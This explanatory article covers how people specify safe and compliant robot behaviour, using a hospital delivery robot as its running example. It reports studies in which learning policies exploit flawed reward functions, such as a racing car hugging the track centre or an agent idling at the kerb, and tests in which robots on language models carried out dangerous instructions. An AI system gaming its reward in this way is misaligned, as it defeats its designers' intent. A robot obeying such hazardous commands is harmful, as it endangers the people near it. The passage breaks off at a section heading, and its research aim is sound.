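# Human-in-the-loop specification of safe and compliant robot behaviour

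## What it means to specify safe and compliant behaviour

A specification of robot behaviour states which behaviour is acceptable, precisely enough that someone can judge whether a given behaviour meets it. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) describes it as a precise expression of what a robot must do, what people would prefer it to do and what it must not do. For a long time, makers of industrial robots could leave most of this unstated because factories kept people and machines apart. *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics* (Eder, Harper and Leonards, 2014) points out that an engineer could then assure safety by showing that the separation worked, which is usually much easier than showing that the robot itself is safe. Robots that share corridors, kitchens and roads with people are not separated from them, so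 somebody has to specify what the robots may do. In human-in-the-loop specification, people look at behaviour and say what is wrong with it, engineers turn the answers into formulas, rules or training data, and people's later judgements are used to correct the result.

A wheeled robot that delivers meals and medicines along a hospital corridor can illustrate all the concepts. It shares the corridor with patients, nurses and visitors. The hospital has a few written rules (keep right, stay under a posted speed, keep out of certain wards at night), and the people have unwritten expectations.

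### Safe and compliant

*Auditing Robot Learning for Safety and Compliance during Deployment* (Bharadhwaj, 2021), which calls for human auditors to check trained robots, treats safety and compliance separately. In the paper, safety concerns catastrophic failures that affect the robot or the people and objects around it, while compliance concerns social norms and human preferences. Slightly broader definitions are more useful across different kinds of robot. Under these, behaviour is safe if it causes no harm to people, property or the robot, and compliant if it follows the applicable laws, social norms and human preferences, whether or not harm is at stake. A robot's behaviour in a corridor can be safe and compliant, safe but not compliant, compliant but not safe, or neither.

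| | Compliant | Not compliant |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | The robot slows for a visitor, passes on the right with plenty of room and delivers the meal. | At night the robot takes a short cut through a closed ward. It touches nobody and wakes nobody. |
| **Unsafe** | The robot keeps right and stays under the posted speed, but the floor is wet and it slides into a trolley. | The robot speeds along the wrong side and knocks a patient down. |

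The wet floor is hard to classify as compliant but unsafe. Nobody prefers a robot that slides into trolleys, so if "human preferences" is read broadly, the robot was never compliant and that cell is empty. The cell is still worth keeping because people state rules and preferences in advance and cannot foresee every floor condition. A robot that follows every stated rule and preference can still do damage, and when it does, the fault lies in the specification. The short cut through the ward calls for a different response because an accident count would never reveal it. Someone who knows the night rule has to notice it.

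Requirements for a robot's behaviour can also conflict across different levels. For example, a hospital's rule may be to keep right, but a nurse pushing a bed may wave the robot to the left. Whoever writes the specification has to decide which takes priority.

### Physical safety and the feeling of being safe

*Integrating Perceptions* (Pandey, Parasuraman and Doshi, 2025) distinguishes physical safety, which depends on measurable quantities such as distance, speed and orientation, from perceived safety, which is a person's own assessment of the risk. Abrupt or unpredictable movement can make people uneasy even when the robot is at an objectively safe distance. Linard's lecture slides, *Reinforcement Learning and Human-Robot Interaction*, add normative safety, meaning adherence to standards and good practice. Fitting the delivery robot with a new sensor to prevent collisions is an example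 of normative safety. Comparing the number of accidents with and without the sensor measures objective safety, but not whether people trust the system.

Laboratory work gives some idea of how felt safety varies with distance. In *The effect of robot speed on comfortable passing distances*, Neggers, Cuijpers and colleagues (2022) had 32 people walk down a temporary corridor 2.2 m wide while Pepper, a wheeled humanoid robot, approached at 0.35 m/s. On a seven-point scale, average comfort was 4.12 when the robot passed at 50 cm and 6.65 at 110 cm, and from 90 cm onwards an extra 10 cm made no significant difference. In a second experiment with an industrial vehicle, people were less comfortable when it overtook them (4.55) than when it passed them head-on (5.51), and higher speeds lowered comfort. Comfort is not quite the same as felt safety, but *Bridging Requirements, Planning, and Evaluation*,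 a review of research on robots that move among people, reports that discomfort around a moving robot often goes with a lower sense of safety.

These measurements do not yield a rule by themselves, because comfort rises gradually with distance and there is no natural point at which to draw the line. Neggers and colleagues show that if a score of 6 is taken as acceptable, a threshold they call arbitrary, the robot should pass at about 80 cm. That distance runs from the centre of the robot to the centre of the person, and the gap between their edges is only about 36 cm. A hospital rule to "keep 80 cm away" could therefore mean two quite different distances unless it said where to measure from.

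People also differ in how safe they feel near a robot, which Pandey and colleagues try to capture with a safety score between 0 and 1. They take the distance between person and robot, subtract a minimum distance and an allowance for the robot's stopping distance, divide by the difference between a comfortable distance and the minimum, and raise the result to a personal exponent. With their example limits of 0.46 m and 3.7 m, a stationary robot 2.08 m away scores 0.5 for someone with an exponent of 1 and 0.25 for a more nervous person with an exponent of 2. They fitted the exponent to the answers of 61 participants in a mock rescue, in which the robot carried some participants while others stood by. The answers fell into a few types, which suggests that a designer might need only a few settings. Participants who were carried felt less safe with repeated exposure, so a designer cannot assume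 that everyone gets used to the robot. The participants were students with an average age of 20, and frail patients may well answer differently.

Felt safety fits most naturally under compliance, since it concerns how people want a robot to treat them, but it overlaps with safety because prolonged stress is arguably a harm. The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires makers of machines that share a space with people to address both the risk of dangerous contact and the psychological stress that the interaction may cause. A robot that regularly frightens patients could therefore violate the regulation even if it never touches them.

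### Policy, trajectory, reward and constraint

The robot's policy is the mapping from what it observes to what it does. Engineers may program it by hand or let the robot learn it. Running the policy produces a trajectory, which is the record of the robot's states (such as its position and speed) and actions over time. A segment is a stretch of a trajectory, such as the eight seconds in which the robot passed a visitor. People can seldom judge a policy directly, especially when it is a neural network with millions of parameters, so they judge trajectories and infer what they can about the policy.

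In reinforcement learning, an algorithm searches by trial and error for the policy that earns the robot the highest total score from a reward function. What people want from a delivery is hard to write as a formula, so engineers write a proxy reward that stands in for it. Bharadhwaj gives the example of a robot that should hand someone a cup of water but may learn to bring the cup to the person and then drop it.

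Suppose the delivery robot earns 10 points for a delivery, loses 0.1 points for each second it takes and loses 2 points for each second it spends within half a metre of a person. A visitor is blocking part of the corridor. If the robot waits 30 seconds for the visitor to move, it loses 3 points. If it squeezes past, it spends one second within half a metre of the visitor and loses 2. Squeezing past scores one point higher, so a good learning algorithm will learn to do it. The engineers can raise the penalty from 2 points to 5, which makes waiting the better choice here, but squeezing past will still score higher when a visitor stands there for more than 50 seconds.

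A constraint is a limit that the robot must not cross, whatever the reward for crossing it, but it can stop the robot from making progress. In a corridor 1.4 m wide, a robot and a person who each take up half a metre leave a gap of at most 0.4 m, even if both keep against the walls. A robot that must stay half a metre from people cannot pass and has to wait or back out. Eder and colleagues point out that a robot that learns from reward has to try undesirable actions to find out that they are undesirable. It may therefore break a safety requirement during training that the finished policy respects. If it trains in the real corridor, the people there need protection from the start.

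### Verification and validation

A specification makes two separate checks possible. Verification establishes whether the behaviour meets the specification. *System Verification*, an entry in the systems engineering reference SEBoK, defines it as confirming with objective evidence that a system fulfils its specified requirements. Validation establishes whether the specification expresses what people want. IEEE's topic page *System Validation* notes that a system can pass every verification check and still fail validation if the requirements were wrong, incomplete or misunderstood.

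Suppose the delivery robot must always stay at least half a metre from any person. The engineers test it for a month and it never comes closer, so verification succeeds. Then a visitor complains that the robot followed her from the lift to the far end of the ward, 60 cm behind her. The robot obeyed the rule, so the fault is in the rule. According to *STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), a specification is invalid if someone can find behaviour that meets it but violates the user's intent. One such trajectory is enough to show that a specification is wrong, but it may still be wrong even if a hundred other trajectories are good.

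Hurley and colleagues quote the safety researcher Nancy Leveson as saying that nearly all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements, and few from errors in carrying them out. They offer no count to back this sweeping claim. Even a weaker version would mean that a good share of safety work lies in validation, which needs the people whose intentions are at stake and for which engineers have far fewer tools than for verification. Computers can do much of verification, sometimes with mathematical proof. Eder and colleagues make the related point about trust that assurance is both an objective property of the system and a condition of its users, who may never use a flawless machine if nobody can show them that it is flawless.

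### Rules in signal temporal logic

A computer can verify behaviour only against rules it can evaluate, and "keep a respectful distance" is too vague. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for rules about measured quantities over time. Its basic statements compare a measurement with a threshold, as in "distance is at least 0.5 m", and three operators specify when such statements must hold.

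"Always", written G for "globally", requires a statement to hold at every moment. The rule G (distance ≥ 0.5) requires the robot to stay at least half a metre away from people. "Eventually", written F for "future", requires a statement to hold at least once, usually within a time limit. For example, F[0,120] (at the ward door) requires the robot to reach the door within 120 seconds. "Until", written U, requires one statement to hold up to the moment when another becomes true. The rule (speed ≤ 0.3) U[0,20] (distance ≥ 2) limits the robot to 0.3 metres per second until the nearest person is at least two metres away, which must happen within 20 seconds. A rule can also combine operators by nesting them. "Whenever someone raises a hand, stop within two seconds" is an "eventually" inside an "always".

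The robot breaks the "until" rule if a visitor lingers near it for 25 seconds, even if it moves slowly the whole time, because the second statement does not become true in time. Someone who only wants the robot to go slowly near people should write an "always" rule instead: at every moment, if a person is within two metres, speed is at most 0.3 m/s.

Such mistakes are easy to make. Tumova and colleagues illustrate a related logic with a mobile robot that should keep off an epoxy floor, but they write this requirement as "not always epoxy". That formula requires only that the robot be off the epoxy at some moment, so a robot that crossed the floor on every round would satisfy it. They evidently meant "always not epoxy". Hurley and colleagues found that people often misjudge which behaviour an STL rule allows.

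STL can also measure the margin by which a trajectory satisfies or violates a rule. This margin, called robustness, is positive for satisfaction and negative for violation. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020) explains it as roughly how far the measurements could shift before the result changes between satisfaction and violation. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) gives the robustness of the single comparison "value at least threshold" as the value minus the threshold. The robustness of an "always" rule is the lowest result over time, and that of an "eventually" rule is the highest.

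Suppose the delivery robot passes a visitor and records four distances, 1.2, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.9 m. The rule is "always at least 0.5 m away".

robustness = min(1.2 − 0.5, 0.8 − 0.5, 0.4 − 0.5, 0.9 − 0.5)
= min(0.7, 0.3, −0.1, 0.4)
= −0.1

The robot broke the rule, coming 10 cm too close at the worst moment. The average of the four margins is +0.325, which would have hidden the violation, and that is a good reason to use the minimum for a safety rule. But the minimum also discards information, because a robot that stays 0.4 m from a patient for a full minute gets the same −0.1 as one that comes that close for an instant. The result also depends on how accurately the distance is measured and between which points. If the sensor can err by 15 cm, a robustness of −0.1 does not establish that the robot broke the rule. If the 0.4 m was measured from centre to centre, as in the corridor experiment of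 Neggers and colleagues, bodies of the size in that experiment would already have been touching.

When a specification joins two rules with "and", its robustness is the smaller of the two rules' robustness values. This is a problem when the rules concern different quantities, because the result depends on the units. With margins of 0.3 m in distance and 0.2 m/s in speed, the overall robustness is 0.2, the speed margin. If speed is measured in centimetres per second, its margin becomes 20, and the overall robustness is 0.3, the distance margin. Somebody has to choose the scales, and that choice determines which rule counts for more.

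### Learning from comparisons

Many preferences are hard to write as thresholds. A nurse may be unable to say how far away the robot should stay but can easily say which of two recorded passes she liked better. Such a judgement between two trajectories is called a comparison. Comparisons avoid one weakness of rating scales, which is that ratings can depend on the order of trials. In the first experiment of Neggers and colleagues, the same set of distances earned an average comfort rating of 6.19 when the robot moved further away from trial to trial and 5.64 when it moved closer, probably because participants scored each pass against the one before it.

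To learn a reward function from comparisons, engineers need a model of how people choose. The usual one carries the names of the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. Let R_A and R_B be the total rewards of trajectories A and B. The chance that a person prefers A to B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R_A − R_B))).

If the two trajectories have equal rewards, the chance that a person chooses A is 0.5. If A's reward is higher by 1 point, the chance is 0.73, and if it is higher by 3 points, the chance is 0.95. Under the model, people sometimes choose the worse trajectory, and they do so more often when the rewards are close.

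Learning uses the formula in reverse, to estimate the reward's weights from people's choices. Suppose the reward is 5 points per metre of clearance minus 0.1 points per second. Trajectory A passes a patient at 0.9 m and takes 40 seconds, so it scores 0.5. Trajectory B passes at 0.5 m and takes 30 seconds, so it scores −0.5. The gap is 1 point, so about 73 people in 100 should prefer A. If 90 do, clearance matters more to them than the assumed weights imply. With the time penalty held fixed, the best fit raises the value of clearance to about 8 points per metre, which widens the gap to 2.2 points and raises the predicted share to 90 in 100.

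The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, so adding 100 points to both leaves every prediction unchanged. Comparisons can therefore show that one pass was better than another, but not that either was good enough, and a safety limit such as half a metre has to come from some other kind of judgement. The basic model also assumes a single reward behind all the answers. A split of 73 to 27 may mean that everyone mildly prefers A or that 27 patients firmly want the robot to hurry up, and the fitted reward is the same in both cases.

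### Judge, encode, test, observe, revise

In practice these pieces form a loop. First, nurses, patients and the hospital's fire officer watch the robot, or recordings of it, and say what behaviour is acceptable. Engineers encode these judgements as a reward function, a constraint, an STL rule or a set of labelled examples. They then test whether the robot's behaviour meets what they have encoded, which is verification. Next, they observe the robot among people who had no part in writing the rules. This step provides most of the evidence for validation, because visitors do things that no test included. Eder and colleagues describe runtime monitors, programs that check the robot's behaviour against its safety requirements as it acts and block whatever would violate them. Such monitors enforce only the encoded rules, so they cannot detect problems that the rules leave out.

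When something goes wrong, whoever decides on the fix has to find out whether the robot broke a sound rule or obeyed a poor one. If the robot came within 0.4 m of a patient, it broke a sound rule, and the engineers should repair or retrain it. If it trailed a visitor down the ward at 0.6 m, it obeyed a poor rule, and more training on that rule would only make it trail people more reliably. In that case, the hospital needs a new rule about following people, and the robot needs to be tested again, because a month of compliance with the old rule is no evidence that it will obey the new one.

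## A 2021 proposal in which auditors mark segments of behaviour

Turning a judgement into a formula can lose part of what people meant. In a short paper for the 2021 Conference on Robot Learning, Homanga Bharadhwaj proposes that people watch the robot and mark stretches of its behaviour as acceptable or not, so that their marks largely take the place of a written rule. The paper contains no experiment, and Bharadhwaj offers the proposal as high-level guidance, not a finished framework, but it is simple enough to test with arithmetic.

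Bharadhwaj's example is a robot that moves a cup of water across a table. Engineers would normally reward it for getting the cup to the right place, but that reward doesn't discourage it from spilling water on electronic equipment along the way. A careful person would push the equipment aside before touching the cup. Bharadhwaj doubts that a fixed reward or a simple constraint can capture such common sense, and concludes that people have to keep giving feedback while the robot learns.

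### From marks to a specification sheet

The auditors first choose the tasks and a proxy reward for each. For handing over the cup, this could be one point if the cup reaches the person's hand and zero otherwise. The robot trains on that reward, and at fixed intervals the auditors inspect the segment it has just produced. Each auditor gives the segment a tick if it was both safe and compliant, and a cross otherwise. They then combine their marks into one. After a tick, training continues with the same reward. After a cross, the auditors swap the reward for another from a set they have prepared, perhaps one that subtracts points for tilting the cup.

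When training ends, the auditors mark the robot's whole trajectory on each task and calculate the fraction of segments with a tick. These fractions go on a specification sheet that accompanies the robot, so that users can decide which tasks to give it. Bharadhwaj's sample sheet illustrates the format with made-up scores for three tasks: 0.87 ± 0.11, 0.52 ± 0.08 and 0.67 ± 0.12. The number after the ± is the standard deviation across auditors, so it describes how much the auditors differ, not how much the robot's behaviour varies from day to day.

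Bharadhwaj calls the final marking "verification", but it is at least as close to validation. The auditors compare behaviour directly with what they want, so a robot cannot gain approval merely by satisfying a badly written rule. But the marks cover only behaviour that the auditors have seen, whereas a rule such as "stay at least half a metre away" also applies to future trajectories.

The auditors are not very independent either, because they choose the tasks, supply the rewards, steer the training and then grade the result. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026), a review of 58 publications on auditing AI systems, lists independent external auditors among the requirements of aerospace certification. To meet that requirement, Bharadhwaj's scheme would need a second group of people to do the final marking.

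### Counting the votes

The paper leaves open how the auditors should combine their marks. Suppose that three auditors watch the cup robot, that each catches 60% of unsafe segments and that they make their mistakes independently. A majority vote catches an unsafe segment when at least two of them do:

3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³ = 0.648

That is about 65%, hardly better than one auditor. If a single objection is enough, the pool misses a bad segment only when all three auditors miss it, so it catches 1 − 0.4³ = 0.936, or about 94%. But the pool also raises more false alarms. Suppose each auditor wrongly objects to 10% of good segments.

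| Rule | Unsafe segments caught | Good segments rejected | Expected score of a faultless robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| One auditor | 60% | 10% | 0.90 |
| Majority of three | 65% | 3% | 0.97 |
| Any objection among three | 94% | 27% | 0.73 |

During training, every rejected segment leads to a change in the reward. If 5% of segments are unsafe, about 85% of the changes under the "any objection" rule would be responses to safe behaviour, compared with about 45% under a majority vote. The stricter rule therefore makes more sense for the final marking, where the auditors can replay a disputed segment and discuss it.

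All of this assumes that the auditors make mistakes independently, but auditors who watch the same recording will tend to miss the same things. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *SafeStage*, a set of 97 simulated tasks for testing robot-arm safety, that brief contacts and small clearance violations can be hard to see on video. If all three auditors always miss the same segments, the pool catches 60% under either rule.

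The sample sheet reports a standard deviation across auditors, which requires a separate fraction for each auditor. Averaging those fractions is not the same as voting on each segment. Suppose the three auditors each object to a different one of 20 segments. Every auditor's fraction is 0.95, so the sheet would show 0.95 ± 0, whereas a majority vote would give 1.00 and the "any objection" rule would give 0.85. A reader would take the zero to mean complete agreement, although no two auditors objected to the same segment.

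### What the fraction hides

Even with perfect auditors, a robot that carries a cup for 19 segments and drops it in the twentieth scores 0.95. If the auditors divide the same trajectory into 40 segments and the drop falls within one of them, the score rises to 0.975. Over 20 deliveries, a score of 0.95 could mean that the robot dropped the cup once in every delivery, or that it made 19 perfect deliveries and failed every segment of the other. The share of deliveries without a cross would be more useful to the person receiving the cup, because it is zero in the first case and 95% in the second.

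A robot can also be marked compliant for doing very little. In *ManiGuard*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested robot arms that follow verbal instructions on simulated household tasks. Policies without extra training for these tasks looked 78–83% safe, but they broke the safety rules in 30–54% of the runs in which they engaged with the task. Bharadhwaj's fraction has the same weakness unless the auditors treat standing still as non-compliant.

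Showing that a failure is rare takes many trials. If the robot drops the cup with probability p on each delivery, the chance of 100 independent deliveries without a drop is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.03. A run of 100 deliveries without a drop therefore gives a 95% upper bound of about 3% on the failure rate. Lowering that bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 deliveries without a drop. The 20 segments of one delivery do not count as 20 trials, because the same grip on the same cup affects all of them. *Inspect Robots* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing robots that run on language models, used 20 trials per task. Even with no failures in 20 trials, the upper bound is 14%.

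Such bounds hold only under conditions like those in the test, and a small change in the wording of an instruction can take the robot outside those conditions. *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models* (Karnik, Hong and colleagues, 2024) used a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, to write new instructions for tasks that a robot model had already learned. On one benchmark, the robot model's success rate fell from 90% with the original instructions to 53% with the new ones. On another, it fell from 79% to 3%. Bharadhwaj wants auditors to test robots under controlled variations of the task and the surroundings, but a sheet with one number per task cannot show which variation caused the failures.

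### One mark for two kinds of fault

A cross does not record whether the segment was unsafe or non-compliant. A robot that spills water on a laptop gets a cross, and so does one that hands over the cup so slowly that the person gives up waiting. A user might tolerate the slow robot but refuse to have the other one in the house. The engineers also need to know the difference, because a reward for speed could fix the slow robot but would probably make the spilling worse.

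Later benchmarks often keep separate scores, but usually for success and safety rather than for safety and compliance. In tests by Luo and colleagues, four policies completed 34% of their runs but completed only 10% safely, so about 71% of the successful runs were unsafe. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) reports that 15 tabletop policies with success rates above 90% were unsafe in 18–28% of their episodes. It also scores the severity of the worst violation, which a tick or a cross cannot record.

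Leet and colleagues allow several criteria for the same trial, such as whether the robot refuses a dangerous instruction and whether it limits the harm while carrying it out. They told robots running on six language models to put a can of compressed air on a burner, a screwdriver in a toaster and a lithium power bank in a pot of water. No model refused any of these instructions more than 5% of the time. A robot that carries out such an instruction does what the user asked but endangers everyone in the room, and a single mark would not show both.

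*EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), which cites Bharadhwaj, proposes a separate score for rules about permission. One of its seven measures counts actions that the robot can perform but is not permitted to perform, such as opening a restricted door. It would count the delivery robot's short cut through a closed ward at night.

Marking by segment also records when the harm appeared, which may be well after the mistake. If a robot spills water on a laptop, its mistake was lifting the cup without first moving the laptop, and the segment in which it did so may have looked fine. Luo and colleagues deal with this by assigning each task to the earliest stage at which safety should have changed the robot's behaviour. In 27 of their tasks the hazard is present from the start, such as a bottle standing on a coffee can that the robot has to move. The policies broke the safety requirement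 in 92% of runs on these tasks, and in 91% when the instruction described the hazard and the precaution to take. This supports Bharadhwaj's suspicion that training for the task alone does not teach a robot to clear the table first.

### The auditors' time

Bharadhwaj concedes that people cannot be expected to watch a robot train for hours or days. With ten-second segments, two days of training would produce 17,280 segments, and three auditors would have to make nearly 52,000 marks in total.

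One remedy is to collect fewer marks, and outside the training run. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (2022) has a labeller judge actions as safe or unsafe between episodes. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) lets users label synthetic behaviour, so a robot can learn that dropping cups is bad without dropping any.

*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) comes closest to Bharadhwaj's segment marking. Its algorithm requests labels only for trajectories that contain enough unfamiliar situations, and the evaluator marks a segment unsafe if any moment in it is unsafe. In a comparison of ways to choose trajectories, this method used about 1,950 queries and did better than the alternatives did with 2,000. However, a script that knew the right answers supplied all the labels, and the researchers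 note that they still need to try the method with people. In the simulated driving tasks, the script had to label each time step separately, because untrained policies drove so badly that every long segment would have been marked unsafe and the algorithm would have learned nothing.

Other researchers automate the auditor. In a sample of 240 videos, the automatic checks of Luo and colleagues flagged 99% of the runs that human reviewers considered unsafe, and the reviewers agreed with 96% of the flags. But the checks use exact positions and contacts from the simulator, which are not available in a real kitchen. Models that judge from video are less accurate. In *OSCAR* (2026), a vision-language model matched human labels on 78 of 100 clips of real robots. It accepted 10% of the failures and rejected about a third of the successes, and it judged only success, not safety. *Reconstruction or Semantics*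 (2026) found moderate agreement between two such models and used their consensus, so the problem of combining votes remains even when software replaces people.

In *RegHarness* (2026), a language model audits a robot's plan, its code, each step and the final result, and can tell the robot to try again, make a new plan or stop. Leet and colleagues are more cautious and still have people assess the recordings of trials. They automate the set-up and execution of those trials, which lets them test an additional model in three to eight hours.

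### Changing rewards and where they come from

Swapping the reward can disrupt training, because a policy that has adapted to one reward may have to unlearn part of what it learned, and neural networks can lose old skills while acquiring new ones. Bharadhwaj suggests leaving enough time between swaps, using methods from continual learning, and training several policies on slightly different rewards.

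Chirra and colleagues avoid the swap by keeping the task reward fixed, so the robot is always rewarded for delivering the cup. They use the labels to learn a separate cost function, which changes as new labels arrive, and the policy has to keep its total cost below a limit. On seven of 11 benchmark tasks, the method achieved roughly 80% or more of the best score of an algorithm given the true costs. It tends to be too cautious, because it counts a harmless moment as unsafe if that moment appears mostly in segments where something else went wrong. The researchers prove that a policy that is safe under the learned costs is also safe under the true ones, but the proof requires correct labels and feedback on every state, so it would not apply with auditors who miss 40% of unsafe segments.

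Training on good examples removes the need for a reward. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned policies on 8,000 demonstrations that completed the task and passed the safety checks at every step. After fine-tuning, one policy engaged with the task in 84% of runs, up from 41%, and the share of those runs with a violation fell from 54% to 21%. More demonstrations of the same kind did not close the remaining gap.

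For Bharadhwaj, the most important difficulty is where the alternative rewards come from. If the auditors could not write a good reward at the start, it is unclear why the prepared set should contain one. A cross also gives them little help in choosing. The cost function of Chirra and colleagues removes the need for a prepared set, at least for safety. *ROVER* (2025) divides the work differently, with regulators scoring the policy against formal rules and designers adjusting the reward. Ready-made reward models could also supply alternatives. The bibliography of *RoboJev* (2026) lists two general-purpose ones from 2026, RoboReward and Robometer, but also a benchmark of how such models can give contradictory results when someone paraphrases the instruction.

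### Specification sheets in practice

Little like Bharadhwaj's sheet has become standard. *ROBOGATE* (2026) notes that a strict pass-or-fail check before release is normal in software engineering but has no established equivalent in robotics. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) compares published robot models on a report card, and most entries for safety and recovery are "not reported". About two thirds of the 58 publications that Davis and colleagues reviewed proposed a new way of auditing instead of applying an existing one, and only 6.9% concerned robots. Their literature search ended in November 2024, before most of the robot benchmarks described above appeared.

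A useful sheet would also have to identify the robot by more than the name of its model. *Same Weights, Different Robot* (2026) points out that the controller's settings determine how a network's outputs become movements, so two robots with identical networks can behave differently. If the manufacturer changes those settings after the audit, the sheet no longer describes the customer's robot.

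## How engineers write reward functions for driving

Bharadhwaj's auditors would change the reward whenever they saw the robot misbehave. Engineers who trained driving policies already worked in much the same way, but without auditors. They wrote a reward, watched what the car learned to do, adjusted the reward and trained again. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examines the reward functions this practice produced in papers from 2017 to 2020. Its findings describe how researchers worked in that period, so they don't show what carmakers use now.

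### Nineteen papers on learning to drive

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications, made up of every paper on reinforcement learning for driving that they could find at leading robotics and machine-learning venues and some from respected venues that specialise in autonomous driving. They studied 10 closely. Only one of the 10 fully described its reward function, the conditions that end a drive, the length of a time step and the discount factor, a number that makes later rewards count for less. For the other nine, they got the missing details by writing to the authors, so an outside auditor with only the publications would have had an incomplete specification.

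They then applied eight checks. Failing any of the first four means the reward has a flaw, while failing any of the last four is only a warning.

| Check | Question | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Does the reward pay for a way of driving instead of a result? | Clearly yes in 13 of 19 papers |
| Preference order | Does it rank two drives as people would? | No in 7 of the 9 papers that allowed the calculation |
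| Risk tolerance | Does it demand an acceptable crash rate? | No in all 9 |
| Loopholes | Does it pay for a bad habit that the policy has learned? | One example, a racing car that clung to the middle of the track |
| Missing attributes | Does it leave out something people care about? | No count; passenger comfort is an example |
| Redundant attributes | Does it count the same harm twice? | No count; separate penalties for collisions and repair costs would overlap |
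| Trial and error | Did the designers tune it until the policy looked right? | Yes in all 8 cases where the authors described the process |
| Incomplete description | Does the paper omit part of the problem? | Yes in 9 of 10 papers |

Shaping means rewarding the learner for steps that usually lead to a good result. Engineers are tempted to use it for driving because the car arrives only once per trip, and an algorithm learns slowly from such rare rewards. But those steps do not always help. One paper penalised every lane change, so a car would lose points even for moving over to give an erratic pedestrian more room. Some shaping methods provably leave the best policy unchanged. Eight of the 10 papers studied closely used shaping, but none of the eight discussed such a guarantee or separated the shaping from the reward for the actual goal.

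### How many crashes a reward tolerates

Suppose a car earns 1 point per metre and loses 100 points per crash. A parked car scores 0. A car that crashes once every 100 metres earns 100 points and loses 100, so it also scores 0. If it crashes once every 150 metres, it nets 50 points per crash, and a learning algorithm will select that policy over staying parked. The break-even distance between crashes is the crash penalty divided by the reward per metre.

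Knox and colleagues began with an easier comparison, between a car that stays parked and one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. People would presumably prefer the parked car. With the toy reward and a route of one kilometre, the crashed car scores 500 − 100 = 400 and the parked car scores 0. Seven of the nine published rewards also scored the crash higher. The reward published with the driving simulator CARLA gives about 501 points for the crash, 0 for staying parked and 1,003 for arriving. Its explicit penalty for wrecking the car is 0.00002 points, which the car earns back by driving a fiftieth of a millimetre. The reward discourages a crash mainly through the loss of points for the remaining 500 metres. It therefore encourages a policy to avoid crashing, but not to refuse a trip on which it will probably crash.

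The other two rewards put the three outcomes in the right order, so the reviewers calculated how much risk they tolerate. Let p be the chance of a successful drive. Driving and staying put are equally good when

score(parked) = p × score(success) + (1 − p) × score(crash).

One of the two rewards was for crossing an intersection. The car loses 0.01 points every fifth of a second, loses 10 for a crash and gains 1 for reaching the other side. By the reviewers' estimate, a successful left turn scores 0.8, a crash halfway scores −10.1, and standing still until the time limit scores −1. Solving for p gives

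p = (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) = 0.835.

Turning therefore scores better than waiting if the car crashes on fewer than about one turn in six. Each turn is about 20 metres long, so this threshold is one crash every 110 metres of turning.

The strictest of the nine rewards breaks even at about one crash per kilometre. Knox and colleagues estimate that drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17 crash roughly once in 2,000 km. The toy reward would need a crash penalty of about 2 million points to set even this standard.

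These figures depend on assumptions about speeds and route lengths, and they ignore discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training. One of the nine rewards was meant for a racing game, but no plausible change in the assumptions would close a 2,000-fold gap.

A more serious objection is that a huge penalty may stop the car from learning to drive at all. An untrained car crashes constantly, so standing still may earn it more reward than driving, and a car that learns to stand still gets no practice. The reviewers suggest starting from a policy that can already drive, or starting with a small penalty and raising it as the driving improves. In the second case, the final penalty would still reflect how much risk people accept.

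### Tuning by trial and error

Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. They wrote the reward as a weighted sum of terms, trained a policy, and changed the weights or the terms until the car drove well enough. Engineers can follow this process without working out the crash rate that the weights imply.

Revising a reward can improve the specification, for example when a designer watches the car tailgate and realises that the reward should have included following distance. It is riskier to revise a reward because one algorithm failed to learn from it. The new reward may suit that algorithm, trained for that length of time, and work badly with anything else.

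Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, tested whether this happens. They surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts, 92% of whom had used trial and error to design their most recent reward function. Their experiments used a small grid world instead of driving so that they could state exactly what counted as success. Food is in one corner of the grid and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Success is measured by the number of steps, out of 200, in which the agent is not hungry.

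A reward in this world consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The researchers allowed nine values for each number and removed the obviously wrong combinations, which left 5,196 rewards. They trained agents on these rewards with different learning rates and discount factors, and also compared different learning algorithms. They ranked the rewards by how well the agents did at the real task. The rankings from different set-ups were largely uncorrelated, so a reward that worked well in one set-up could be among the worst in another.

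Next, 30 experts each chose an algorithm, its settings and a reward, and tried to train the best agent they could. Of these, 68% overfitted the reward, choosing one that suited their own set-up but did worse than some alternative across a wider range of set-ups. 53% wrote an invalid reward, one whose best possible policy differed significantly from what they intended. An invalid reward is the more worrying fault, because a better learning algorithm would only bring the agent closer to that unintended policy.

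Booth and colleagues traced some of the invalid rewards to a misunderstanding. The experts tended to grade each situation by how good it was, but a learning algorithm adds the grades up over time. Suppose an engineer gives a car 1 point for each second of good driving and 0.5 points for each second of waiting safely at the kerb. Each grade looks reasonable, but a car that drives a ten-minute trip earns 600 points and then stops earning, while a car that never leaves the kerb passes 600 points after 20 minutes and keeps earning. Unless something ends the episode sooner, the best policy is to stay at the kerb.

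All this happened in an environment with only four numbers to choose and a known measure of success. A reward function for driving has many more terms, and there is no agreed measure to test them against.

### Wrong weights, wrong concepts and wrong scope

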